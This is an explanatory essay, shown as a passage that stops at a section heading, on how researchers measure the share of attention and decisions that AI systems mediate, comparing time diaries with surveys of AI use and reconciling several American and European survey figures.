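# Measuring how much of human attention and decision-making AI systems mediate

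## What it means for AI to mediate attention and decisions

An artificial intelligence (AI) system mediates when it stands between a person and the information, option or action that the person ends up with. It does this when someone asks a chatbot which fridge to buy, and also when someone scrolls through videos that an algorithm has chosen and ordered, though she may not think of that as using AI. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) calls such systems algorithmic intermediaries because they carry information or action from one party to another. A telephone line does this too, but in his account algorithmic intermediaries also reshape what they carry and adapt as they operate. His examples include social networks, online shops, search engines, chatbots, app stores and email, where filters sort messages before anyone reads them.

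No official statistic measures the share of people's attention or choices that passes through AI systems, but several groups want one. Goldschlag (2026) argues in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that tracking AI's effects on the economy requires knowing how many workers use it and how. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN telecommunications agency, wants to track gaps in use between richer and poorer people (*Terms of Reference 2025*). Public health is another reason to measure use. Members of an ITU expert group suggested in *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence through household surveys* (2025) that frequency of use might serve as a proxy for well-being or digital dependency. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit as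 AI replaces their participation.

### Five degrees of mediation

An AI system can select what a person sees, inform her, recommend something to her, draft something for her, or decide and act in her place.

Selection is easy to overlook because it has already happened by the time the app opens. Company records in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), an antitrust case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, show that Americans spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Most of what replaced that content is short videos by strangers, which an AI system picks. TikTok users spend more than 70% of their time on the For You page, a feed that the algorithm assembles by predicting which video the user will most want to see next.

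An AI system informs when it answers a question and leaves the person who asked to weigh the information. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, imagines a diner in a new city who asks for restaurants within a ten-minute walk, notices that one specialises in shellfish, and looks up how common shellfish allergies are (roughly 3%). This information already existed, and AI only made it quicker to find. Villiger distinguishes this from cases where the system generates new information, such as the probability that a particular prisoner will reoffend. A judge can't trace that probability back to an existing study of the prisoner, as the diner can with the allergy figure.

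When a system makes a recommendation, it also ranks the options. In Villiger's account, it predicts the person's preferences, so she no longer has to work out the value of each option. He gives the example of Netflix, where about 75% of what people watch "apparently" comes from personalised recommendations. Platforms also use the word "recommendation" for their feeds, but a feed keeps supplying the next video, while a viewer has to pick a film from a ranked list.

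Hancock, Naaman and Levy set out to define drafting, as a degree of mediation, in *AI-Mediated Communication* in 2019, before chatbots were common. They studied messages between people in which a computational agent works on the sender's behalf "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". The agent's contribution can range from a corrected spelling to a whole letter. Their example is Gmail's suggested replies, which the user can accept, edit or ignore. They point out that even ignored suggestions may prime the writer's wording, an effect that a count of accepted drafts would miss.

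At the far end, the system makes a choice and carries it out. For example, an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to take actions such as clicking or buying, can find a flight and pay for it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists deciding and implementing as separate capabilities, a distinction worth keeping because a system can do much of one without the other. A hiring system that screens out most applicants makes much of the hiring decision, even though a manager signs the offer. A program that pays a bill on the date its owner entered only carries out the owner's decision.

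The five degrees are not a scale of influence. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that AI can settle what a decision is about before anyone makes it, by turning need into a predicted cost and merit into a score. A selection that removes an option may therefore matter more than a draft that the writer discards. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addressed the same difficulty in engineering. It split automation into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allowed a machine to do nearly everything at one stage and very little at another. It also warned that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. Someone who still makes every choice herself, but from an AI summary, may choose differently than she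 would have without it.

### Advice and delegation

A person who asks an AI system for information or advice still makes the decision, while delegation means leaving a decision or task to the system. Hancock and colleagues describe this in terms borrowed from economics, with the human as a principal who gives a small or large amount of authority to an agent.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate each level with the same request to a hypothetical agent, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the work herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she wants it to. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, perhaps hands over the reading while keeping the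 data analysis, and can take back any part of the work. A consultant can comment, ask for changes and pause the agent, but the agent does the work and she may have no way to take over. Approvers and observers do even less than consultants.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. Developers can make a very capable agent stop and ask before each step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. The capabilities of the newest models are therefore a poor measure of how much people actually leave to them.

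The same term can also mean different things in different schemes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, sorts them by whether they grade the agent's tasks, the agent's role or the user's role. In one that grades the agent's role, "AI as a consultant" is a system that does substantial work only when a human calls on it, which is close to advice. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the human is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative, which is close to delegation.

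### Conscious and unnoticed use

Conscious use of AI means that the person knows she is using it. In unnoticed use, she does not recognise the AI because it is built into a product such as search, feeds or maps. The ITU group recommended that household surveys ask only about conscious use, because respondents often cannot tell whether they have used AI. It gave automatic translation and recommendation systems as examples of tools that people use unknowingly. The group conceded that this restriction limits what a survey can find out.

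A month later, ITU presented the work in a set of slides, *Measuring AI through Household Surveys* (2025), with stricter wording, under which respondents know they are using AI "and have decided to do so". The added condition matters for features like the AI summary at the top of search results, which many people recognize as AI but never asked for.

A Gallup (2025) survey of 3,975 American adults at the end of 2024 gives some idea of how much AI use goes unnoticed. Only 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week. But when the survey asked about six particular products, including Siri, Google Maps and Instagram, 99% had used at least one, according to Semafor's *Most people don't know AI is backing their everyday apps*. The figures are two years old, and the 99% depends heavily on which products were listed, but the 63-point gap is large enough to allow for these weaknesses.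 Wording also matters in two Pew Research Center figures compared in Brookings's *How are Americans using AI*. 57% of American adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, but only 33% said they had ever used a chatbot.

AI systems can mediate decisions about people who don't use them. For example, an AI screening system can reject a job applicant without her using it, knowingly or unknowingly. Any method that starts from a person's own use of AI will miss such cases.

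### Two fractions and an invented day

Two fractions turn all this into something measurable:

attention share = minutes spent with AI systems or AI-selected material ÷ waking minutes

decision share = choices in which an AI system played a stated part ÷ all choices counted

The numerator is the amount that counts as mediated, and the denominator is the total. For attention, the total is fairly easy to define because it is measured in time. Decisions have no natural unit, so a researcher has to define what one decision is and what part the AI must have played in it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions "made primarily by AI systems". Researchers would have to define "major" and "primarily" before they could count these decisions. Broadening the criterion from "made by AI" to "informed by AI" would either leave the share the same or raise it.

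Ruth, a hypothetical person, is awake for 16 hours (960 minutes). She spends 24 minutes using a chatbot, 10 reading AI summaries in search results and 90 watching a recommended video feed. An AI agent also books a trip for her while she is busy with something else.

Ruth's attention share is 24/960, or 2.5%, if we count only the chatbot. If we also count the summaries and the feed, it is (24 + 10 + 90)/960 = 124/960, or 12.9%. The second figure is about five times the first only because it counts more of the same day's activities.

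Both figures are calculated correctly, and scholars also disagree about whether to count the feed. Lazar would readily include it. Hancock and colleagues left feeds and other ranking algorithms out of their definition because they thought including them would make the concept too broad to be useful as a research framework. That is a fair reason for people who study messages, but a weaker one for anyone who wants to know how people spend their time, since the feed takes up almost three quarters of Ruth's 124 minutes.

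Her day is plausible, though she watches a lot. According to estimates in EMARKETER's *How TikTok and YouTube helped Meta beat FTC antitrust case*, American adults spend about 18 minutes a day on TikTok, 38 on Facebook and Instagram together, and 35 to 44 on YouTube. The total is 90 to 100 minutes, not all of it on recommended video. She also sleeps less than the average American, who slept 9.03 hours a day in 2025 according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That average leaves about 898 waking minutes. With that much waking time, her two shares would be 2.7% and 13.8%, so an error about sleep changes the shares far less than a disagreement about how to count feeds.

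Overlapping activities are harder to measure. If Ruth had the feed running while she cooked, the 90 minutes could be counted as video, cooking or both. The official American figures count only a person's main activity at any given time, as the bureau notes in *Time spent in personal care activities averaged 9.8 hours per day* (2026). That rule could leave some of the feed out of her attention share. If every activity is counted in full instead, the total for a day can exceed 24 hours.

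The trip shows why one fraction is not enough. The time the agent spends comparing flights while Ruth is doing something else adds nothing to her attention share, but the agent may have chosen where she sleeps for a week. Those choices belong in the decision share, and its value for the same day depends on what counts as a decision.

Most published figures report a share of people, which also differs from a share of minutes. Suppose half the population spent 24 of 960 waking minutes on a chatbot, as Ruth does, and the other half never used one. A survey would show that 50% of people use chatbots, but the attention share for the whole population, on the same narrow count, would be 1.25%.

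### Four families of method and two kinds of error

A time diary records everything a person did in one day, with start and end times. Surveys of conscious use ask people whether they use AI, how often and what for. In experience sampling, researchers ask people short questions several times a day about what they are doing at that moment. Usage logs, also called telemetry, are records that a device, a browser or an AI provider makes automatically. Researchers can obtain some of these logs through data donation, in which people export their own records from a service and give them to the researchers.

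Whichever method researchers choose, they have to ask how valid it is, meaning how well it measures what it is meant to measure. A chatbot company's log might record Ruth's 24 minutes to the second. It would be an excellent measure of her time on that chatbot, but it would miss 100 of the 124 minutes that count toward her attention share in the wide sense. The ITU members' idea of using frequency as a stand-in for well-being raises the same doubt, since a person may consult a chatbot constantly because her job requires it.

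Random error varies unpredictably, making a result too high one time and too low the next. Surveying a few thousand people instead of everyone produces this error, which Gallup put at no more than 2.6 percentage points either way for its own survey, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Four times as many respondents would roughly halve that margin, to 1.3 points.

Systematic error pushes every result in the same direction, and a larger sample does not reduce it. The ITU group gave an example when it warned that people asked "Have you used AI?" may under-report because they are unaware of what they use. If Gallup had interviewed every adult in the country, there would have been no sampling error, but the answer to its general question would still have been around 36%. A constant systematic error would at least leave the trend intact, but this one could change. If people learn to recognise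 the AI in their maps and feeds, reported use will rise even if nobody's habits change.

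## The case for time diaries

The main argument for time diaries is that they must account for all 1,440 minutes of a day, so respondents can't report more time on one activity without reporting less on another. Someone who tells a pollster that she spends two hours a day with a chatbot doesn't have to account for the rest of her day. If she enters those hours in a diary, she has two fewer left for work, television and sleep, and a day that doesn't add up to 24 hours is easy to spot.

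The entries in a time diary must add up to 24 hours, but individual entries can still be wrong. If a respondent forgets 20 minutes with a chatbot, she will record them as something else and the total will still be 24 hours. But a diary also measures waking time, the denominator of the attention share, which neither a chatbot company's records nor a yes/no question about AI can provide. The estimate that the average American is awake for 898 minutes a day comes from a diary survey. It is probably a little low, because that survey counts lying awake at night as sleep.

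A diary can also show which activities people spend less time on as others grow. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), the average time Americans spent on games and leisure computer use rose from 25 to 37 minutes a day between 2015 and 2025, while socialising fell from 41 to 35. That doesn't prove that screen use displaced socialising, but a survey that asked only about screens would have missed the decline.

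Diarists don't have to know what AI is. A person who writes "watched YouTube for an hour" has recorded something useful about her exposure to AI-selected material, even if she has never thought about how YouTube picks videos.

### A phone call about yesterday

The US Census Bureau conducts the American survey all year on behalf of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It selects households from those that have recently finished a series of interviews about employment, randomly picks one person aged 15 or over from each, and assigns that person a day of the week. If the day is Monday, an interviewer telephones on Tuesday. If nobody answers, the interviewer tries again on later Tuesdays, for up to eight weeks.

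The interviewer asks what the person did from 4 a.m. on Monday to 4 a.m. on Tuesday, in order, and how long each activity lasted. For most activities, the interviewer also asks where the person was and who else was there. If the person was doing two things at once, the interviewer asks which was the main one, and records whichever the person mentioned first if they can't choose. The interviewer doesn't record the other activity unless it was looking after children under 13.

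Interviewers then turn each description into a six-digit code. Ordering groceries online becomes 070101, where 07 means consumer purchases, the first 01 means shopping and the second 01 means groceries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics discards interviews with fewer than five activities, or with more than 180 minutes that the person refused to describe or couldn't account for. It keeps smaller gaps in a residual category, which also includes some travel and ambiguous entries and averages 16 minutes a day.

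About 6,100 people gave interviews in 2025. Half of the diaries cover Saturdays and Sundays, so statisticians weight them down to two sevenths, the weekend's share of the week. A government shutdown left no diaries for September 30 to November 11, so the Bureau used diaries from the rest of the quarter to represent the missing weeks. Because AI use is growing so fast, that substitution would probably make the autumn figure slightly too high.

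### Ten-minute slots

European countries use a different design, set out in Eurostat's *Harmonised European Time Use Surveys (HETUS) 2018 Guidelines* (2019). Everyone in the household aged ten or over fills in a diary for the same two days, one weekday and one weekend day. Each day has 144 slots of ten minutes, and each slot has five columns:

- the main activity
- anything else the person was doing at the same time
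- whether she used a computer, smart device, the internet or something similar for either activity
- where she was, or how she was travelling
- who was with her

People describe their activities in their own words, ideally at intervals during the day, and coders later match the descriptions to a list of 116 detailed codes.

Each slot can have only one main activity, so coders need rules for slots with several activities. If a family talked over supper, supper is the main activity because the talking resulted from it. If two unrelated activities follow each other within a slot, the first is normally the main activity unless the second was clearly longer. But Eurostat puts a short spell of cooking ahead of a longer spell of listening to the radio, because cooking takes more concentration. Under these rules, a three-minute question to a chatbot in the middle of cooking would almost certainly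 count as a secondary activity, if the cook recorded it at all.

In *Time Use Diary Design for Our Times*, Sullivan, Gershuny and Lamote de Grignon Perez moved the European columns online. They object to online diaries that lead people through the day one activity at a time and tie every other answer to the start and end of the main activity. In such a diary, a 15-minute snack during five hours of work is recorded either as five hours of snacking or not at all. Ten minutes on a phone during a half-hour meal will probably go unrecorded.

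In one version of the time diary, a person picks an activity from a menu and drags it across a timeline of the day. She then fills in separate rows for second activities, devices, company, place and enjoyment, each with its own start and end times. On a computer, the whole day stays visible, so she can see gaps and mistakes. The diary takes about 26 minutes to complete.

When Sullivan and colleagues tried the design on a national sample in the United Kingdom in 2023, the average day had 16.8 episodes (stretches of time in which nothing recorded changes) based on main activities alone, and 24 based on every row. Researchers in the field treat a high count as a sign of a careful diary. Some of the increase is arithmetic, since an extra row can only split episodes, never merge them. But the extra rows also let people record things like picking up a phone halfway through dinner.

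### Where AI use goes now

The published 2025 American results have no category for AI, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon 2025*, the list of codes and examples that coders use, doesn't include it either. The closest entries involve "Alexa or similar technology" (Alexa is Amazon's voice assistant). The lexicon codes ordering groceries through Alexa as grocery shopping, comparing car prices as researching a purchase, making a shopping list as household organisation, and hearing the news as listening to the radio.

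Coders classify an activity by its purpose, without recording that an assistant was involved. If they treat chatbots the same way, they will count planning a holiday with ChatGPT as household planning, and drafting a report with it at the office as work.

AI-selected material is also split across categories. Watching YouTube videos is counted with television, while checking Instagram is counted as leisure computer use, so Ruth's 90 minutes of recommended video could fall into either category, depending on the app. The 12-minute rise in games and leisure computer use may include some time with chatbots, but that category also covers board games, and the published averages don't separate the two.

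To fill the gap, the Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to accompany the diary with questions about AI, on which it invited comments in July 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics 2026). According to the notice, quoted at length in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers will ask whether people have used AI tools and for which tasks. Analysts will then compare groups of people and relate AI use to time spent on work, education, household production and leisure. The interviews are due to start in January 2027 and run for two years, though the Bureau still needed clearance from the White House budget office when FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) appeared.

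No other federal survey links AI use to a full day's activities, so this one will be an advance. Whether it yields an attention share depends on how its questions are worded. If interviewers ask only once whether the person used AI that day, analysts can compare the days of users and non-users but can't add up the minutes of AI use. Asking about each activity would be better, though a "yes" beside five hours of work could mean five minutes with a chatbot or the whole afternoon.

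### An activity of its own, or a column

The simplest remedy would be to add "using an AI system" to the list of activities. This would take little effort, and the result would fit into the 24-hour total. But people usually use AI to do something else. When an office worker spends an hour drafting with a chatbot, the coder has to choose between work and AI. Coding the hour as AI would make paid working time appear to fall as offices adopt chatbots, while coding it as work would again leave the AI use unrecorded.

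European rules make a separate code harder still. A country may add its own codes, but each must fit inside exactly one European code. Eurostat gives the example of sauna bathing in Finland, which fits under washing. A code that covered homework, holiday plans and tax returns would not clearly fit under any single European code.

The alternative is to add a column for AI use beside every activity. A teacher would write "prepared lesson" as her main activity and tick the AI column for the slots in which she used a chatbot. The diary would then show her AI use without reducing her recorded working time. Eurostat did this for computers and phones. It added a device column and barely changed the activity list, which grew only from 108 to 116 detailed codes. The guidelines already allow countries to add further columns.

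The British data show how much a diary's columns can affect its measure of computer use. Sullivan and colleagues found that 3,754 adults averaged 18 minutes a day of computer use as a main activity, and 28 minutes when it was also counted as a second activity. The average rose to 200 minutes when they counted all the time in which people reported using a tablet or desktop computer. That time can include watching a film streamed to a tablet, so it doesn't measure attention to computers. But it is eleven times the first figure, and a survey that recorded only main activities would have missed nearly all of it. The ratio for AI could be quite different, but AI is spreading into other activities in much the same way.

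A column introduces rounding errors. Suppose Ruth's 24 chatbot minutes consist of 14 at work, 6 while cooking and 4 in a shop. If she ticks every ten-minute slot in which she used the chatbot, the 14 minutes take up at least two slots and the shorter bouts at least one each, so she records 40 minutes or more. If she ticks only slots in which it took up more than half the time, she records between 10 and 30, depending on where the bouts fall. A follow-up question about minutes would correct much of this but lengthen the diary. Even with the rounding, a column seems clearly better than a separate activity, because its errors don't affect the figures for work and cooking.

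### How precise the answer would be

Suppose 20% of people use a chatbot on a given day, for 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. (The standard deviation describes how widely individual users differ from the average.) The mean for the whole population, including the 80% who spend no time on it, is

0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes.

To find the spread across the population, take the mean of the squared minutes. For users it is 30² + 40² = 2,500, and for everyone else it is zero, which gives 0.2 × 2,500 = 500 overall. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 500 − 36 = 464, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 21.5 minutes. With 8,000 diaries, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error in the mean, is

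21.5 ÷ √8,000 = 0.24 minutes.

The 95% interval would run from about 5.5 to 6.5 minutes.

With the 6,100 interviews of 2025, the standard error would be 0.28 minutes. Design effects, the losses of precision that come from how a sample is drawn and weighted, increase it further. Weekend diaries make up half the sample but are weighted down to two sevenths of the total. If chatbot use varies as much on weekdays as at weekends, this weighting raises the variance by about 18% and the standard error to 0.30. Other weights would add something more. At 0.30, a change between two years would have to exceed about 0.8 minutes to be distinguishable from chance.

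That is precise enough to track a fast-growing activity across the whole population, but estimates for small groups are much less precise. With 300 diaries from teenagers, for example, and the same pattern of use, the interval would run from about 3.6 to 8.4 minutes, even before accounting for design effects.

These intervals don't account for forgetting. If diarists leave out a third of their chatbot time, the estimate will settle at 4 minutes instead of 6, a shortfall of 2 minutes, which is several times the standard error.

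A single day per person also can't show whether the 20% are the same people every day or whether everybody uses a chatbot one day in five. The mean is 6 minutes either way, but the two societies are very different. Diaries from two days per person help to distinguish them. If the users are always the same, 20% of people will record a chatbot on at least one of the two days. If everyone has an independent one-in-five chance each day, 36% will.

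### Short uses, side activities and unattended agents

Much AI use, such as asking a 20-second question, is too brief for people to record in a diary. Six such questions take two minutes, which is a tiny share of 898 waking minutes but would be a third of the 6-minute average in the example. Diaries are therefore least reliable when the uses are short and the total is still small. These omissions matter even more when measuring decisions, since a 20-second answer can determine which medicine someone buys. Researchers can establish how much goes unrecorded only by testing people's recall against logs.

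AI use is often a side activity, which is a strong objection to the American design but a much weaker one to diaries in general. Time-use researchers have faced the same problem with childcare. In the British survey, adults recorded an average of 30 minutes a day of childcare as a main activity, another 31 minutes as a second activity, and a further 166 minutes of doing something else with a child present. The American survey asks extra questions about when a child under 13 was "in your care", and finds 5.1 hours a day of such care among adults who live with a child that age. Sullivan and colleagues prefer a continuous column, because a question asked afterwards imposes an interpretation that the person may not have had at the time. The same worry applies to asking about AI use after the diary is finished.

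An agent that works unattended, like the one that booked Ruth's trip, adds no minutes to a diary. That is correct for the attention share, but it means people could hand over more of their affairs while their recorded AI use held steady or fell. A question modelled on "in your care" could record when an agent was working on someone's behalf. But it would measure only how long the agent ran, and an agent that spends an hour comparing flights may decide less than one that accepts a refund in ten seconds.

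Unnoticed use is a particular problem for the AI column. People can see that they are holding a phone but not that an algorithm has ranked what is on it, so they would mostly tick the column for use they were aware of. Researchers could estimate some of the rest afterwards. During the pandemic, Sullivan, Gershuny and others assigned an infection risk to each combination of activity, place and company in people's diaries, without asking anyone to judge the risk. A similar table could assign a share of AI-selected material to each app. More than 70% of time on TikTok goes to its algorithmic feed, so an hour on TikTok would count as at least 42 minutes of AI-selected material. This would work only if coders kept the name of the app, which the current American codes do not require.

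### Commercial estimates

For now, the only available numbers come from market research. EMARKETER's *Generative AI is the fastest-growing screen time activity* estimates that the average American adult spends 16 minutes a day with chatbots and similar services, and that users spend more than 30. Out of 898 waking minutes, 16 minutes is an attention share of 1.8%. This is a narrow share because it leaves out AI summaries in search results and AI built into other products.

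The figure is a forecast that EMARKETER (2026) bases on other firms' estimates, company reports, trends in device ownership, its own research and interviews. Unlike a diary estimate, it does not come from a single sample that could be used to calculate a standard error.

EMARKETER counts overlapping time in full, so an hour on the phone in front of the television counts as an hour of each. By this method, Americans spend 13.5 hours a day with media. More than five of those hours are television, about twice the 2.6 hours that the Bureau of Labor Statistics finds for television as a main activity. Adding the Bureau's averages for sleep, work, household activities and eating to the 13.5 hours gives a 29-hour day.

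Counting each use in full is reasonable for advertisers, who want to know how long they can reach people on each screen. It is also reasonable for measuring chatbot use alone. Someone who uses a chatbot for ten minutes with the television on has still used it for ten minutes, though the American main-activity rule might wrongly record none of them. But adding the categories together can count the same minutes twice. If Ruth questions a chatbot for ten minutes while her recommended videos play, the commercial figures add up to 20 minutes of AI mediation in ten minutes. A diary with an AI column puts both uses in the same slot and counts that slot once.

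## The case for surveys of conscious AI use

A survey question about AI takes a few seconds to answer, while the British online diary takes about 26 minutes. Statistical offices can therefore put such a question to hundreds of thousands of people, including the many who never open a chatbot and leave no record with any AI company. Limiting the question to conscious use also makes the answers easier to interpret. People can usually tell whether they have used ChatGPT, but their answers about AI in general depend on both what they do and what they know about software.

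### The international recommendation

The ITU subgroup that recommended this approach brought together statisticians, policymakers and technical specialists. They met online five times between March and July 2025 and agreed to define AI as technologies that "imitate logical reasoning, learning, planning and creativity", which Statistics Austria had adapted from the European Parliament's definition. They wanted only questionnaire designers and interviewers to see this definition, because technical language can confuse respondents, especially in translation or where literacy is low.

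Survey questions should name something respondents can recognise. For example, asking whether someone has used a chatbot to get information gives them a specific experience to try to remember, unlike asking whether they have used AI.

The subgroup did not settle whether to organise questions by activity, such as translating text, or by domain, such as education. People recognise activities more easily, but new ones keep appearing, which makes it hard to compare one year with the next. Domains are more stable and match government policy areas, though a respondent may not think of job hunting with a chatbot unless the question mentions it. The subgroup wanted more cognitive testing before choosing, to find out how trial respondents understand the questions.

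The subgroup gave priority to five topics: whether people use AI, whether they are aware of it, how often they use it, in which areas of life, and for which activities. Under the first topic, it would count people who notice that a company has added AI to an app they already had. Despite the limits it had acknowledged, the subgroup argued that household surveys could still track the spread of AI and the gaps between groups. According to ITU's *EGH summary and conclusions* (2025), the full expert group agreed and extended the subgroup's mandate so it could propose sets of questions.

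### Europe's question

Eurostat asks people whether they have used generative AI tools in the last three months "to create content like text, images, programming code, or videos", and gives six examples, including ChatGPT and DALL-E. National statistical institutes first asked about generative AI in 2025, when they surveyed around 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 (Our World in Data, 2026). Eurostat found that 33% had used such tools.

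With that many respondents, sampling error is only about 0.2 points either way before design effects. The wording probably matters much more, since someone who asked a chatbot which train to catch may not think she created any content. Brazil's survey covers the same three months but asks simply about using tools such as ChatGPT. The UK's Office for National Statistics asked in 2023 how far people had "chosen to use" AI in the past month, and Austria asks whether people have ever used it to generate content.

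A European Commission poll from February and March 2026 found that about 40% of Europeans use generative AI at least weekly, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*. A weekly figure should be lower than a three-month one, so either use grew fast in the intervening year or the two surveys differ in their samples and questions.

Official survey questions also lag behind the technology. Officials discussed the questions for Eurostat's 2023 survey in 2021, approved them in February 2022 and had published the legal acts by November 2022, the month in which OpenAI released ChatGPT (Attwenger 2024, *Measuring how people use AI*). Updating the questions more often would keep them relevant but break the time series. ITU's slides, *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage*, list this trade-off among the main difficulties, along with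 deciding what counts as AI when so many products contain it or are marketed as containing it.

### Five American surveys

American pollsters have moved faster, but their results are less consistent. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the Pew Research Center's survey of chatbot use. The research group Epoch AI ran a poll that asked about AI use in the past week, and Ipsos (2026) published the full questionnaire. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman) compares the poll's results for March and August.

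The other three surveys are about work. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports Gallup's figures, and EMARKETER's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025) gives the wording Gallup used the previous August. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) draws on its household pulse survey, a short questionnaire it sends out every two months. In *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 adults, including 20,275 workers, for Northeastern University.

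| Survey | Question | Reference period | Population and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, for Pew | "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" Users then say how often | None | 5,119 adults, February | 49% use one, 24% at least daily |
| Edelman, for Epoch AI and Ipsos | "about how many days did you use an AI service?" (March wording) | Last week | Adults; 2,021 in March | At least six days: 8% in March, 19% in August |
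| Gallup, reported by Tech Newsday | "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role" | Scale from daily to never | 23,717 employees, February | 50% use it, 13% daily |
| U.S. Census Bureau | Whether the person has used AI for any of 11 job tasks | Last week, for frequency only | Workers, March | 55% have used it |
| Lazer and colleagues, for Northeastern | How often the person uses AI for work | At least monthly | 20,275 workers, June to August | 45% use it |

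The three figures for workers (55%, 50% and 45%) are closer than they look, because each survey uses a different threshold for counting someone as a user. Northeastern's 45% leaves out the 10% of workers who have tried AI only once or twice. Adding them gives 55%, matching the Census Bureau's figure. Gallup's 50% includes any use over a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

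The daily figures agree too. Of the workers whom the Census Bureau counts as users, 24% had used AI every day in the previous week. That is 13% of all workers (24% of 55%), the same as Gallup's figure. Such exact matches are partly luck, because the surveys took place up to six months apart and the Census Bureau gave respondents a very broad description of AI that included machine learning and voice recognition. Another 30% of the workers it counts as users had not used AI at all in the previous week, so only about 38% of all workers had used it that week.

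The Pew and Epoch AI results are harder to reconcile. Pew found that 24% of adults used a chatbot at least daily, but two weeks later Epoch AI found that only 8% used an AI service on six or seven days of the week. Both surveyed the same population, and use can't have changed much in two weeks. The most likely explanation is that Pew asked about a habit, while Epoch AI asked people to count days. Someone who uses a chatbot every working day might well tell Pew "about once a day" but would tell Epoch AI five days, which is below its six-day cut-off.

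That cut-off also affects the trend. A rise from 8% to 19% in five months is far too large to be sampling error in surveys of about 2,000 people, but some of it could come from people who went from using AI five days a week to six. The October wave of Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) replaced "6-7 days" with "5 or more days", so its top category should be larger even if nobody's habits changed.

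Other weekly figures leave the pace of growth uncertain. In Edison Research's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026), the share of adults using a chatbot each week rose from 52% in February to 65% in May. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University poll, also put weekly use at 65% in May, but its earlier figure of 52% was from the beginning of 2025, so the same 13-point rise took more than a year.

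AI use can appear to fall when a survey changes whom its question is about. The Census Bureau's pulse survey put AI use at 57% in June 2025, slightly higher than in March 2026. But USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* explains that the earlier question was whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months. Surveys of businesses give much lower figures than surveys of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while 41% of individuals said in November that they used generative AI for work. Workers can use a chatbot even if their employer hasn't adopted one, and a large firm counts only once however many people it employs.

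The figure falls again when pollsters ask workers how much of their work is done with AI. SSRS's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job* reports that 21% of workers told Pew in September 2025 that at least some of their work was. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to fix a sentence could reasonably say both that she uses AI at work and that it does hardly any of her work.

### Samples and weights

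Northeastern's sample is the largest that covers all adults, but not the most reliable. Lazer and colleagues recruited people through an online survey marketplace, filled quotas for age, gender and race in each state, and adjusted the results to match the population. If people who take such surveys use AI more than others of the same age and education, neither the quotas nor a larger sample will correct for that difference.

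Epoch AI and Ipsos reduce this risk by using a panel recruited from randomly chosen addresses, but they don't remove it, because most people decline to join panels. In Pew's case, 12% responded to its recruitment surveys, 74% of those agreed to join the panel, 40% of the joiners were still active, and 87% of the members selected for this survey completed it. Multiplied together, these give a response rate of 3%.

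Weighting can make up for missing groups at some cost in precision. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) calculates the cost using a standard formula:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

Suppose 1,000 respondents each have a weight of 1 and another 1,000 each have a weight of 3. The weights add up to 4,000 and their squares to 10,000, so the effective sample size is 4,000² ÷ 10,000 = 1,600. Estimates from the 2,000 interviews are only as precise as estimates from 1,600 equally weighted ones.

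### Pew's change of question

Pew's best-known trend, a rise in chatbot use from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, compares answers to two different questions. In 2024, Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, but only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, according to a footnote in *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026). In 2026, it asked everyone "Do you ever use" one.

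The two changes push the trend in opposite directions. A person who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would have said yes to the old question, but might say no to the new one. If one in five of the 2024 users had given up, the new wording would have produced about 26% that year, and the rise would have been 23 points instead of 16.

The filter has the opposite effect and may make growth look larger than it was. In 2024, 28% of adults said they had heard nothing about chatbots, and Pew counted them as non-users without asking whether they had used one. Some may have, but not many, since the awareness question had already named ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. If one in twenty had, the 2024 figure would rise by only 1.4 points. Because this effect is small, the published trend is still more likely to understate the growth in regular use than to overstate it. Pew could have measured the effect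 by giving half of its 2026 sample the old question and the other half the new one.

### The AI that people don't notice

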